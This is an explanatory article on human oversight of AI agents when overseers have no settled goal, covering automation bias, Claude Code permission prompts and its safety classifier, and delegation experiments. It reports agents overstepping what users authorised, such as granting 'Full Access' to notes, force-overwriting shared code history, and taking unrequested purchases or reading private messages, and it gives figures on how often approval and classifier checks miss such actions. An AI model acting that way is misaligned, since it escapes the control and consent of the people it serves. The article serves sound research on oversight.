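# Human oversight of AI when the overseers have no clear goal

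## What does it mean for an overseer to lack clear intentions?

Human oversight of AI is the supervision of an AI system by people who can change what it does or undo its effects. A doctor who can overrule a diagnostic program is an overseer, and so is an office worker who has to click "approve" before a software agent sends an email. Legislators rely on oversight as a safeguard (the EU AI Act requires it for high-risk systems), and researchers have long asked whether overseers have the power, information and attention to catch a system's mistakes. Oversight can also go wrong in a way that is easier to overlook, when a person has a veto, a stop button or the right to set the task but no settled view of what the system should do.

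### Who oversees, and how

The *principal* is the person or body on whose behalf an AI system acts. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) define the principal as whoever has the authority to set or revise the system's goal, who may be different from the people whose interests the system should serve. One system can have several principals. The Decoder reported that in Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, they include the company, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users.

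An *overseer* supervises the system and can change what it does or undo its effects. Often the overseer is also the principal, as when a researcher checks the letters her own assistant agent has drafted. In a hospital, the overseer and the principal usually differ. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person can fill at the same time. For example, a radiologist who reads scans with a diagnostic program is also overseeing it when she overrides its output.

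People oversee AI systems in three settings that matter here. In *approving*, the overseer accepts or rejects an action the system proposes or has just taken. Approval can decay into *rubber-stamping*, in which the overseer's approval hardly depends on the action.

A principal *delegates* by handing a task to an AI agent that plans and carries out the steps by itself. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes "clarity of intent" in its definition of good delegation. Without it, the principal is engaging in *underspecified delegation*, where the instructions leave open choices the principal would care about. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that lawyers and computer scientists both know this problem. An AI agent may make these choices without asking. In one case from *Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of agents that operate a computer, GPT-4.1 had to share some notes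 with a person the user seemed, from the instruction, to know only slightly. It used the default setting, "Full Access".

Approving and delegating overlap in practice. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, found four kinds of oversight work: giving instructions and limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result.

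The remaining setting is *rating*, in which people score or compare a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce outputs like those rated higher. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers often use the ratings to train a second model, the *reward model*, which predicts what people will prefer and then stands in for the raters. Raters don't stop the model or assign it work, but their many small judgments shape how the finished system behaves.

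### Four conditions of effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be mitigating risk, and they identify four things a person needs in order to do so reliably.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. How much an overseer needs depends on the setting. A worker beside a factory robot needs a stop button or manual controls, while someone overseeing a tool that assesses university applications may need only the right to disregard its recommendation. A broken stop button gives the overseer no causal power, and neither does a right to object if nobody acts on objections.

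*Epistemic access* is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation one has to decide about. The overseer has to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would do. A physician with long experience of a disease has better access than a novice because she is more likely to notice when the system's diagnosis is wrong.

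*Self-control* means that a person can decide on any of the available courses of action and follow through. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. That overseer lacks self-control in this sense, even if every button works. A reflex can still count as a decision. In their view, someone who slams the stop button milliseconds before a robot injures a worker acts with self-control.

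*Fitting intentions* are those that suit the overseer's role, above all the intention to reduce risk, with proper regard for the interests of users and other people affected. An overseer of a university admissions system lacks fitting intentions if, for example, they are racist and override the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

On this account, a person is morally responsible for something if they have causal power (they could affect it), epistemic access (they knew enough about it) and self-control (they were in charge of their own actions). Effective oversight also requires fitting intentions, hence the formula "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". The racist in the admissions office shows why responsibility is not enough. He meets all three conditions, so he is fully responsible for what happens to the applicants, but his oversight does nothing to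 protect them.

Effectiveness comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues count overseers as effective if they are effective enough for the context, but don't specify how much is enough. They also use "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms, so anything missing from the four conditions is also missing from their account of meaningful oversight. They mainly have supervisors of working systems in mind, but they think the conditions apply to many other roles in making and running AI, which would include raters. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses two different conditions, taken from the philosophy of control. *Tracking* requires that the system's behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons changed. *Tracing* requires that at least one person understands the system and recognises their moral responsibility for what it does.

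In the summer of 2025, specialists in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German seminar centre, to establish a common basis for studying oversight. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report that the group defined oversight as "a human activity to monitor and intervene in AI-supported tasks", typically while the system is running, with the aim of sufficiently mitigating risks. The group also adopted the four conditions, agreeing that effective oversight depends on all of them.

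Gaube and colleagues, who wrote up the seminar's framework at greater length, add that the overseer should step in when "professional judgment, established criteria, or legal provisions" call for it. They define monitoring as comparing the system's behaviour with benchmarks such as performance thresholds, legal standards or professional norms. The definition therefore presupposes that a standard exists and that the overseer can access it. That is a fair assumption in their main example, a program that looks for bleeding in head scans, but not for a good deal of ordinary office work.

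### Wanting to reduce risk without knowing what to reject

Most of what Sterz and colleagues write about fitting intentions concerns motivation. The overseer must "want to do their job properly". The obstacles are a lack of motivation, ill intent, or a conflicting interest, like that of a human resources manager who is supposed to guard against unfair rejections while inviting only the best candidates to interview. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reduces the condition to the intention to be effective, and suggests supporting it with work that people find motivating and satisfying.

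The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, doubts that anyone can take such motivation for granted. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists "fitting intentions" among the wrong assumptions people make about human operators. The people in its examples had aims, but the wrong ones for an overseer. One example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that from 2016 to 2019 compared the income welfare recipients had declared with tax records, and often turned the discrepancies into debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but managers set targets that rewarded volume, and many employees processed the notices without proper review. The EDPS also cites experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

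On the same list, the EDPS warns against assuming that operators "know what to do". Many organisations give them no clear protocol for intervening, so they cannot tell whether they are expected, or even allowed, to challenge an output. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers using a tool that predicts severe partner violence reportedly often had too little training to know how its scores should affect their decisions.

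An overseer may want to prevent harm, read every item and have full authority to refuse, and still lack a *criterion*, the standard by which she would accept or reject an output. She then has an *unclear intention*, which means that her intention about the outcome is absent, vague, inconsistent, or formed only after she sees what the system produced.

Sterz and colleagues could reply that an overseer without a criterion just lacks knowledge, since epistemic access, as they describe it, includes knowing which effects of an intervention "are most desirable". That is right when somebody has settled the matter and she has not found out. A clerk who does not know the firm's policy on old files can ask. The reply is much less convincing when the overseer is the principal and has not made a choice that is hers to make. Even if there is a fact about what she would choose after long reflection, neither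 she nor the system can consult it until she has done the reflecting.

Baum and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they describe a principal reviewing what her agent did in a case her instructions left open. Her reaction may reveal a weighting she had never written down, or "a genuine uncertainty about what the weighting should be". Li and colleagues distinguish clarifying an existing intention, which supplies information, from establishing a goal, which takes the principal's authority. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) describes people who cannot fully articulate their preferences to an AI agent. Like the principal with an unwritten weighting, they already have preferences and need a better way to express them, which would not help somebody who has yet to form a preference.

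Lacking a clear goal matters more for some harms than for others. An overseer with no idea of the ideal outcome can still stop a robot from crushing a colleague's hand, because this is bad whatever their goals are. Oversight is harder when whether something counts as damage depends on what the principal wanted. A firm might want to keep ten thousand old customer records for their history or might want them gone, and an overseer who doesn't know which can't tell whether deleting them would be damage.

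### The manager and the customer records

Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to "tidy up the customer records" and approves what it proposes, and the result is bad. Several possible explanations have nothing to do with unclear intentions. He may have acted out of ill will because he wanted a rival's sales history to disappear, or had a conflict of interest because his bonus depends on storage costs. He may have been inattentive at the end of a long day and approved the changes without looking. He may have relied on the agent's list because a machine had made it. This is an example of *automation bias*, which means relying on an automated output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. Or he may not have known that two entries under one name belonged to a father and a son.

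In all these cases he could have had a clear idea of what a tidy database looks like. The oversight would improve if someone replaced him, changed the bonus, let him rest, or told him about the son. None of these changes would help a manager who has never decided what "tidy" means.

*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adopts Cohen and Levesque's (1990) definition of an intention as "choice with commitment". Someone who has made such a choice can rule out plans that conflict with it and measure success against it. The manager can fall short of this in four ways.

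The manager's intention may be **absent** on some point. Suppose the agent finds several hundred customers with two entries each. The manager wanted order, but he never considered whether to merge the entries, keep the newer one or leave both alone.

An overseer's intention may be **vague**. Suppose he asks the agent to remove "old" customers but has no cut-off in mind. He would count someone who last bought in 1998 as old, but not someone who bought last month. He has no answer for someone who last bought three years ago, so the agent has to pick a number.

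The overseer's intentions may be **inconsistent**. On Monday he wants a small database that loads quickly, but on Friday he wants the full history for a sales report. Each wish is clear by itself, but an agent that acted on Monday's may have deleted the history he asks for on Friday.

Or the manager may have **formed his intention late**, working out what he thinks only after the agent sends him a list of records it proposes to delete. This is the hardest form to judge, because people do learn what they care about from examples. Baum and colleagues imagine a research-group leader whose agent declines meetings for her. Each refusal looks sensible, but after a week she sees that most of them affected students who wanted supervision, and she recognizes a commitment to mentoring that she had held all along but not written down. The manager may have had no such commitment before he saw the list.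 If the agent sorts it by date, he judges the records by age; if it sorts by revenue, small customers start to look dispensable to him. He then has a *constructed preference*, which a person forms when asked, based on whatever is salient at the time. If he answers while holding no opinion at all, his answer is a *non-attitude*.

An overseer without clear intentions is hard to build into an experiment. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within what their users have authorised, uses a simulated user with a fixed intent and nearly scripted replies. The paper acknowledges that real users may give incomplete or inconsistent instructions, change their preferences, or respond to how an agent frames a request.

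### Three tests

A manager who approves a list because it meets his standard leaves the same record as one who approves it because he has no objection to it. Three questions help to tell the two managers apart.

*Could he say beforehand what he would reject?* Before the agent starts, he might rule out deleting anyone who has an unpaid invoice or has bought within the last two years. He need not foresee everything. Baum and colleagues likewise ask a principal only to state the considerations she can and revise them as cases come in. Asking this reveals absent and late-formed intentions, and pressing him for the exact cut-off reveals vague ones. A poor answer does not prove much by itself, though, because experts may recognise a bad output on sight without being able to state the rule.

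One way to test whether an overseer has clear intentions could be to show him twenty of the same records again a week later, shuffled among new ones. An expert who judges by eye should give mostly the same answers. Frequent reversals suggest that he wants different things on different days or is making up his answers on the spot. But he may also have learned something in the meantime, and consistent answers may only mean that he remembers what he chose.

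One sign that an overseer lacks clear intentions is that his verdict changes with the wording of a request. "Remove 400 inactive entries" and "permanently erase the history of 400 customers" can describe the same operation. If he approves it under the milder description and refuses it under the harsher one, his decision depended on the wording. The comparison is fair only if both versions give him the same facts. Replacing "delete" with "archive" would change the operation itself, and he would be right to answer differently.

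These questions test whether an overseer has a criterion, not whether the criterion is good. The racist in the admissions office could say in advance whom he would turn away, would make the same decisions next week, and would give the same answer however the question was phrased.

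## What happens when people approve an AI system's actions one by one?

An agent that asks permission before each step gives its overseer a veto over everything it does. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, worked roughly like this by default until August 2026. Users usually had to approve each command or file change before it went ahead, and they approved 97% of the requests. In an Anthropic test, about six in seven paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command. They may have stopped reading the requests, or read them without knowing what they would refuse.

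### Automation bias and complacency

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied this kind of failure in a simulated flight task. Some volunteers had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, while others did the task without it. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better at monitoring. Those who had it made *errors of omission*, missing problems because the aid had not flagged them, and *errors of commission*, following its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) still divides the effects of automation bias into these two kinds.

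Professionals make the same mistakes. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes simulator studies in which pilots' error rates reached around 55%, even though the pilots could have checked the information they needed.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research together with work on *complacency*, which means checking an automated system less than it needs. They attribute both to how people divide their attention. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention, and it affects experts as well as novices. It also grows through a process they call "learned carelessness", in which each skipped check that causes no problem makes skipping the next one seem safer. This can happen often with a system that is nearly always right, because most skipped checks cause no problem.

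People who work with an AI agent have competing tasks by design. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that they are trying to get their own work done while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate, safe and appropriate. This commonly leads to *approval fatigue*, in which people who have to approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention to them.

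### Experiments with chatbots and suggested answers

Language models usually give a fluent explanation with their advice. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for when people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. In their first experiment, 359 people solved seven short puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. A third worked alone and got 45.8% right. The others could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others.

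People with the chatbot got 71.0% of the puzzles right when it was accurate. When it was wrong, they got 31.5% right, which was worse than people who worked alone. They consulted it on only about half the puzzles, but when they did, they followed 79.8% of its wrong answers. Their confidence was also 11.7 percentage points higher than that of people who worked alone, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

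A later experiment in the series offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. So a good part of the failure came from a lack of effort, which money and feedback could partly correct.

Bonuses alone may not make reviewers more careful. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect, but participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. Permission prompts have a similar imbalance, since approving takes one click and refusing often means working out what the agent should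 do instead.

The feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiment may therefore have had more effect than the money, although the tasks differ too much to be sure. That kind of feedback is possible only when there is a correct answer, as there is for a puzzle. If the manager with the customer records has never decided what the database is for, nobody can tell him that he was wrong to keep old records.

Doctors also seem susceptible to automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared doctors who received some erroneous advice from a language model with doctors who received only error-free advice. All the doctors had AI training and could choose whether to consult the model. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, reports that diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% among doctors who received only error-free advice and 14 points lower in the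 other group. The gap in choosing the right top diagnosis was 18.3 points.

An older experiment with radiologists shows that expertise can help. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

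Some of this research probably exaggerates the problem, because the evidence of automation bias is much weaker when experts do a realistic version of their own job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks that fitted their work. Most of the nine used either participants with no stake in the task, such as online workers judging whether a criminal would reoffend, or tasks unlike the participants' normal work.

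### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026, it reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* and announced that a classifier would replace most prompts by default for new sessions on several of its plans. The classifier is a model that allows some actions and blocks others. In October, the company said it would extend the change to most Claude apps.

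By June 2026, many Claude Code users had stopped reviewing each action. Nearly half of those who ran it from the command line that month had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

An Anthropic study from early 2026, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (The Greek Courier's 2026 repost of the study). They may have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. But users who have turned off approval prompts can only object by interrupting, so the extra interruptions may partly replace refusals. Anthropic also cautions that some users may have turned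 the prompts off just because they never liked that default.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users approve actions by reflex. The rate alone cannot show this because, as Anthropic accepts, most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, and 30 of them are bad, meaning the user would refuse them if she thought carefully. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves the other 970, or 97%. A reviewer who reads nothing and refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but he can expect to stop only about one of the 30 bad requests (3% of 30 is 0.9).

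More generally, let *b* be the share of requests that are bad, *h* the share of bad requests that the reviewer refuses, and *f* the share of good requests that she refuses. Then:

refusal rate = *b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

Anthropic's usage data show that users refused 3% of requests for approval, but not what share of requests were bad, or what shares of the bad and good requests users refused. If 5% of requests were bad, users refused at most three in five of the bad ones. If only 1% were bad, at least two thirds of the refusals fell on good requests. Counting approvals can't distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one without knowing the share of requests that were bad.

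Planted cases get around this. If researchers slip in a request that they already know is bad, they can measure *h* directly.

In a coding study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, approve or refuse an AI system's actions one by one. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

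The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. The check stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. Another 110 got past both. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, agreed that the check was better than constant prompts but pointed out that it missed 11% of the commands.

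These numbers are much better evidence of rubber-stamping than the 97%, but they have limits. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so a destructive command threatened nothing they owned, and some may have trusted the organisers not to let them do real damage. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it did not, the testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with. Anthropic also commissioned the study and used it to justify a change to its product.

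Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, a model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in what they were working on. In its earlier post, Anthropic called the automated check "arguably a regression" for anyone who really does review every action carefully. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

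### Missing attention or a missing criterion?

We can learn little about unclear intentions from the planted command, because a tester can refuse something plainly dangerous without having decided what the software should become.

Fatigue during the session does not explain most of the misses, though. It accounts for at most the 12-point decline from 17% to 5%, and about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Perhaps they brought the habit from earlier work, or did not care what happened in a test environment.

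Others may have read the prompt without understanding it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and files and found that uninformative prompts played a part in 31. A prompt typically shows a command without its effects. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it can run anything in the script. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the action itself may not contain what a person needs to know, since a step that is harmless alone can be harmful after earlier steps. These overseers lack what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, so they could approve the wrong thing even with a clear goal.

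The experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to isolating the criterion, because its prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's stated goals required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. The study took about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to build up.

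Participants who decided on every action still approved 40% of those that went beyond the task. They approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time but a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time, so they were not rubber-stamping. They seem to have considered whether each action looked useful or harmless rather than whether anyone had asked for it.

Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules (81%), which put off the decision until the agent made a request. When asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task. In total, 60% of such actions went ahead in this group, including those that "allow" rules let through, compared with 40% among people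 who had set no rules.

People who were free to settle the matter in advance mostly left it open, perhaps because they lacked a criterion. Yan cautions that the categories were broad, and that a person can sensibly refuse to make one rule for all deletions. The higher approval rate at the prompts is also partly due to selection, since people who wanted to forbid a kind of action chose "never" and saw no prompt for it. Selection cannot explain why more of these actions went ahead in the group as a whole. The group included some people whom Yan recruited later, without random assignment, but she found a gap of about 20 points after adjusting for the differences between actions.

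The participants had no goals of their own in this imaginary day, and some may have thought that $12 for travel insurance was a good idea. Before the task, Yan had asked them how they wanted an agent to handle some of the same actions. Among those who approved every action one by one, the outcomes matched these preferences about 75% of the time. In the remaining quarter, people may have had inconsistent intentions, or they may have responded sensibly to new details. Participants felt highly in control under every arrangement, including the one that stopped the fewest unrequested actions.

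Working programmers do have some firm criteria. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it administrator rights. About two thirds were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task. The first two rules apply to any project, but a person can use the third only if they know what the task includes. A third had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. The researchers therefore warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only show that someone is tired.

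Boredom cannot explain the mistakes of Anthropic's automated check, because the check is software. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the check took this as permission to force an overwrite of the shared version history. More attention would not have settled what the user meant by "clean up", and if the user had never decided, no reviewer could have found the answer in the record.

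People probably approve plainly dangerous commands mostly because they are not paying attention, the stakes are low, or they cannot understand the prompts. None of these studies measures how often the right decision depends on the user's goal, or how many of the errors in those cases occur because the user has no criterion for deciding.

### Plans and single permissions

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This difference is the most suggestive evidence that people approve commands because they have no criterion for judging them. A plan describes what the agent will do to the project, and users have views about their projects, but they may have no view on which commands the agent should use.

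But one simpler explanation for the gap is that a plan contains many choices. If a user objects to any single choice 3% of the time, independently of the others, and rejects a plan when she objects to anything in it, she will reject a plan with 16 choices 39% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Real choices are not independent, and nobody has counted how many a typical plan contains, but the calculation shows that users could produce both figures by applying the same standard with the same care.

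Attention could equally explain the gap between how people respond to plans and how they respond to permission prompts. Plans come up less often, are written in ordinary language, and typically arrive before the user has started clicking through a long series of prompts. Someone who has approved a plan also has less reason to refuse the commands that carry it out, so a low refusal rate for those commands may only mean that the plan was good.

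Rejecting a plan may not show that the user had a prior intention. She may reject it because it isn't what she already wanted, because she had no idea what she wanted until she saw the plan and disliked something about it, or because she is mostly happy with it and wants a small change. Anthropic's figures do not distinguish these cases.

### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could test the two explanations by varying attention and criteria separately. Programmers would work on their own projects, where they would have something to lose from a bad approval, while the researchers' software intercepted every planted request before it ran. To vary attention, the researchers would ask half the programmers to review every command and the other half to review only one in ten. To vary criteria, they would have half of each group spend ten minutes beforehand writing down what they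 would refuse, while the rest spent that time describing their project's history.

Each programmer would then get two kinds of planted request, with the effects described in plain words. Some would be bad whatever the project was for, such as posting its passwords on a public website. Others would be good or bad depending on the programmer's aims, such as deleting tests for a feature she might or might not want to bring back.

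If inattention is the main problem, programmers who see fewer prompts should refuse more of the dangerous requests, and the writing exercise should make little difference. Decisions on the requests that depend on aims can't be scored as right or wrong, so the researchers would show each request twice, some time apart and in different words, and count how often people reversed their decision. If the main problem is that people lack a criterion for deciding, those who had written down what they would refuse should reverse themselves less often, even when they see many prompts. Writing might just make people more alert, but then they should also refuse more of the dangerous requests.

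The same design could compare how programmers respond to plans and to permission prompts. Some would see "delete the old tests" as a line in a plan, and others would see it as a separate prompt at the same point in the session. Researchers would count objections to that decision rather than rejections of whole plans, which would remove the effect of bundling many choices.

Some programmers might see few approval prompts and write down exactly which actions they would refuse, yet still approve those actions when the agent asks. Neither inattention nor a missing criterion would explain that. Cohen and Levesque define an intention as a choice with commitment, and these programmers would have made the choice without the commitment.

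## What happens when people delegate a task without settling the goal?

A permission prompt shows the user one concrete action, but someone who delegates a whole task may see nothing until the agent has finished. By then, the agent has made many choices that the instruction left open. Economists and lawyers studied this problem in contracts between people long before AI agents existed.

### Why every instruction leaves gaps

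A *complete contingent contract* specifies what an agent will receive for every action in every possible situation, so that serving the principal is always in the agent's interest. Nobody can write one for a real job. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Even this seemingly complete promise omits exceptions that both sides intend. The farmer doesn't have to deliver if a hurricane has wiped out the crop, and the buyer doesn't have to pay for rotten peas.

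Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find the same gaps in a *reward function*, the rule a designer uses to tell an AI system how good each outcome is. Even a rule that is accurate in the situations the designer thought of may be wrong in others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to specify the right one in every case.

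Like contracts, plain-English instructions to an AI agent have gaps, and contract theory offers several reasons for them. The person giving the instruction may not have thought of a case. She may have thought of it and decided it wasn't worth the effort of writing down, or she may be unable to describe what she wants in words the agent could apply. She may leave a point open on purpose because she expects to know more later or trusts somebody else to settle it. She may also stay silent strategically, for example because raising the point would reveal something she wants to hide.

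Not all of these principals have unclear intentions. The one who saves herself some typing knows what she wants. The one who plans to decide later has no view yet, but she knows that and can arrange for the agent to come back to her. Contract theorists mostly assume that the principal has an objective and study how much of it ends up in the contract. But when the manager told his agent to "tidy up the customer records", his objective itself was incomplete.

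When people delegate tasks to other people, shared norms fill many of the gaps in the instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield adapt an example from earlier work on AI accidents, in which a robot is rewarded for moving boxes across a room. When a vase of water is in its way, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't take vases into account. A human worker paid on the same terms would walk around the vase. She would assume her contract implicitly forbids breaking things, since she might have to pay for the damage, lose her good reputation or feel ashamed.

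The two researchers conjecture that any robust way of aligning AI systems must let them draw on outside norms like these. They don't think designers can simply write the norms in. For example, if the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred to those patients.

Modern language models have learned a lot about human customs from text, so an agent built on one would probably leave the vase intact. Its training and the default settings of its tools now settle many of the unstated details that people settle through custom and conversation. That is how GPT-4.1, in the case described earlier, came to share a user's notes with "Full Access".

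Custom can fill the gaps in an instruction only where a community has settled the question. People in most offices agree that an assistant shouldn't break vases, but they have no custom for whether to keep the records of customers who last bought something three years ago. A new human assistant would have no custom to follow either, and would probably ask or find out what the firm did last year. An AI agent that does neither will do whatever its training makes most likely, and the manager may mistake the result for his own choice.

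### Being vague on purpose

A principal can also gain from leaving a goal vague. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this with a standard test of honesty in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants saw the result of a die roll in private and reported it, ten times. Each report earned them the reported number in US cents, from one to six, so they could earn more by lying.

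In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report their own rolls or to have a machine report for them. Those who delegated used one of three interfaces. Some wrote explicit rules, stating which number the machine should report for each of the six possible rolls. Others trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports: one honest, one that sometimes inflated the roll, and one that always reported a 6. The rest set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", with five notches in between.

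Study 2 repeated this with 801 people but let those in the delegation groups choose whether to delegate or report for themselves. The table shows the approximate share who were honest, with 95% confidence intervals. For the three interfaces, the Study 2 column covers only those who chose to delegate.

| How people reported | Honest | Interval, Study 1 | Interval, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
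| Explicit rules | 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Choice of training data | 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Dial between accuracy and profit | 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Köbis and colleagues had predicted more cheating with the training data and the dial than with rules, because both offer "plausible deniability". Someone can turn a dial towards profit without spelling out the lie, even to herself, whereas cheating by rules means writing down something like "if I roll a 1, report a 6".

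The researchers expected the vaguer interfaces to attract more people to delegation, but about half delegated whichever interface they had. They also did not expect honesty to fall from 95% to 75% when people wrote explicit rules. Deniability does not easily explain that drop, because a written rule is at least as explicit as a lie. Perhaps people also find it easier to cheat when something else carries out the act. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press statement about the research, Rahwan similarly describes AI as creating "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions".

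### Undecided, or unwilling to say?

A person can give a vague instruction because she hasn't decided what she wants, or because she has decided and prefers not to say so. The die-roll experiments are more direct evidence of the second. Participants had little to work out, since they could earn more only by lying. Nearly everyone who reported in person was honest, so people evidently knew what honesty required. When the researchers asked a separate group what a machine trained on each set of examples would do, the most common answers were correct, so someone who picked the set containing only sixes probably had a good idea of what she was getting.

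The dial's wording does not explain the result either. In a further study, the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", and found the same pattern.

Still, the dial suits people who haven't made up their minds. A participant who was torn between honesty and a few extra cents could leave it somewhere in the middle without ever deciding, whereas the rules forced her to make six separate decisions. We can't tell from the honesty rates how many people were torn and how many preferred not to know what the machine would report. Researchers could test this by offering everyone who had set the dial a free look at the numbers the machine was going to report, with a chance to change the setting. Undecided people would have a reason to look, while people who preferred not to know would have a reason to decline.

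A clarifying question might help an undecided principal, but an unwilling one left the instruction vague so that she wouldn't have to answer it. An agent usually can't tell which kind of principal it is working for. Köbis and colleagues mention rental-pricing software that its makers advertised as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price" and that became the subject of a US government lawsuit over price-fixing. A landlord who bought it might never have thought about how it would raise rents, or might have preferred not to ask.

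### Dishonest requests to language models

People normally instruct AI agents in their own words, which can be as explicit as a rule or as vague as a dial. In Study 3, 390 people wrote instructions for the die-roll task, for a human agent and for a language model. By their own account, they asked for cheating in about 25% of the instructions, and there was no good evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than humans. That rate is close to the one with explicit rules and far below the one with the dial, so the freedom to be vague does not by itself produce as much dishonesty as the dial did.

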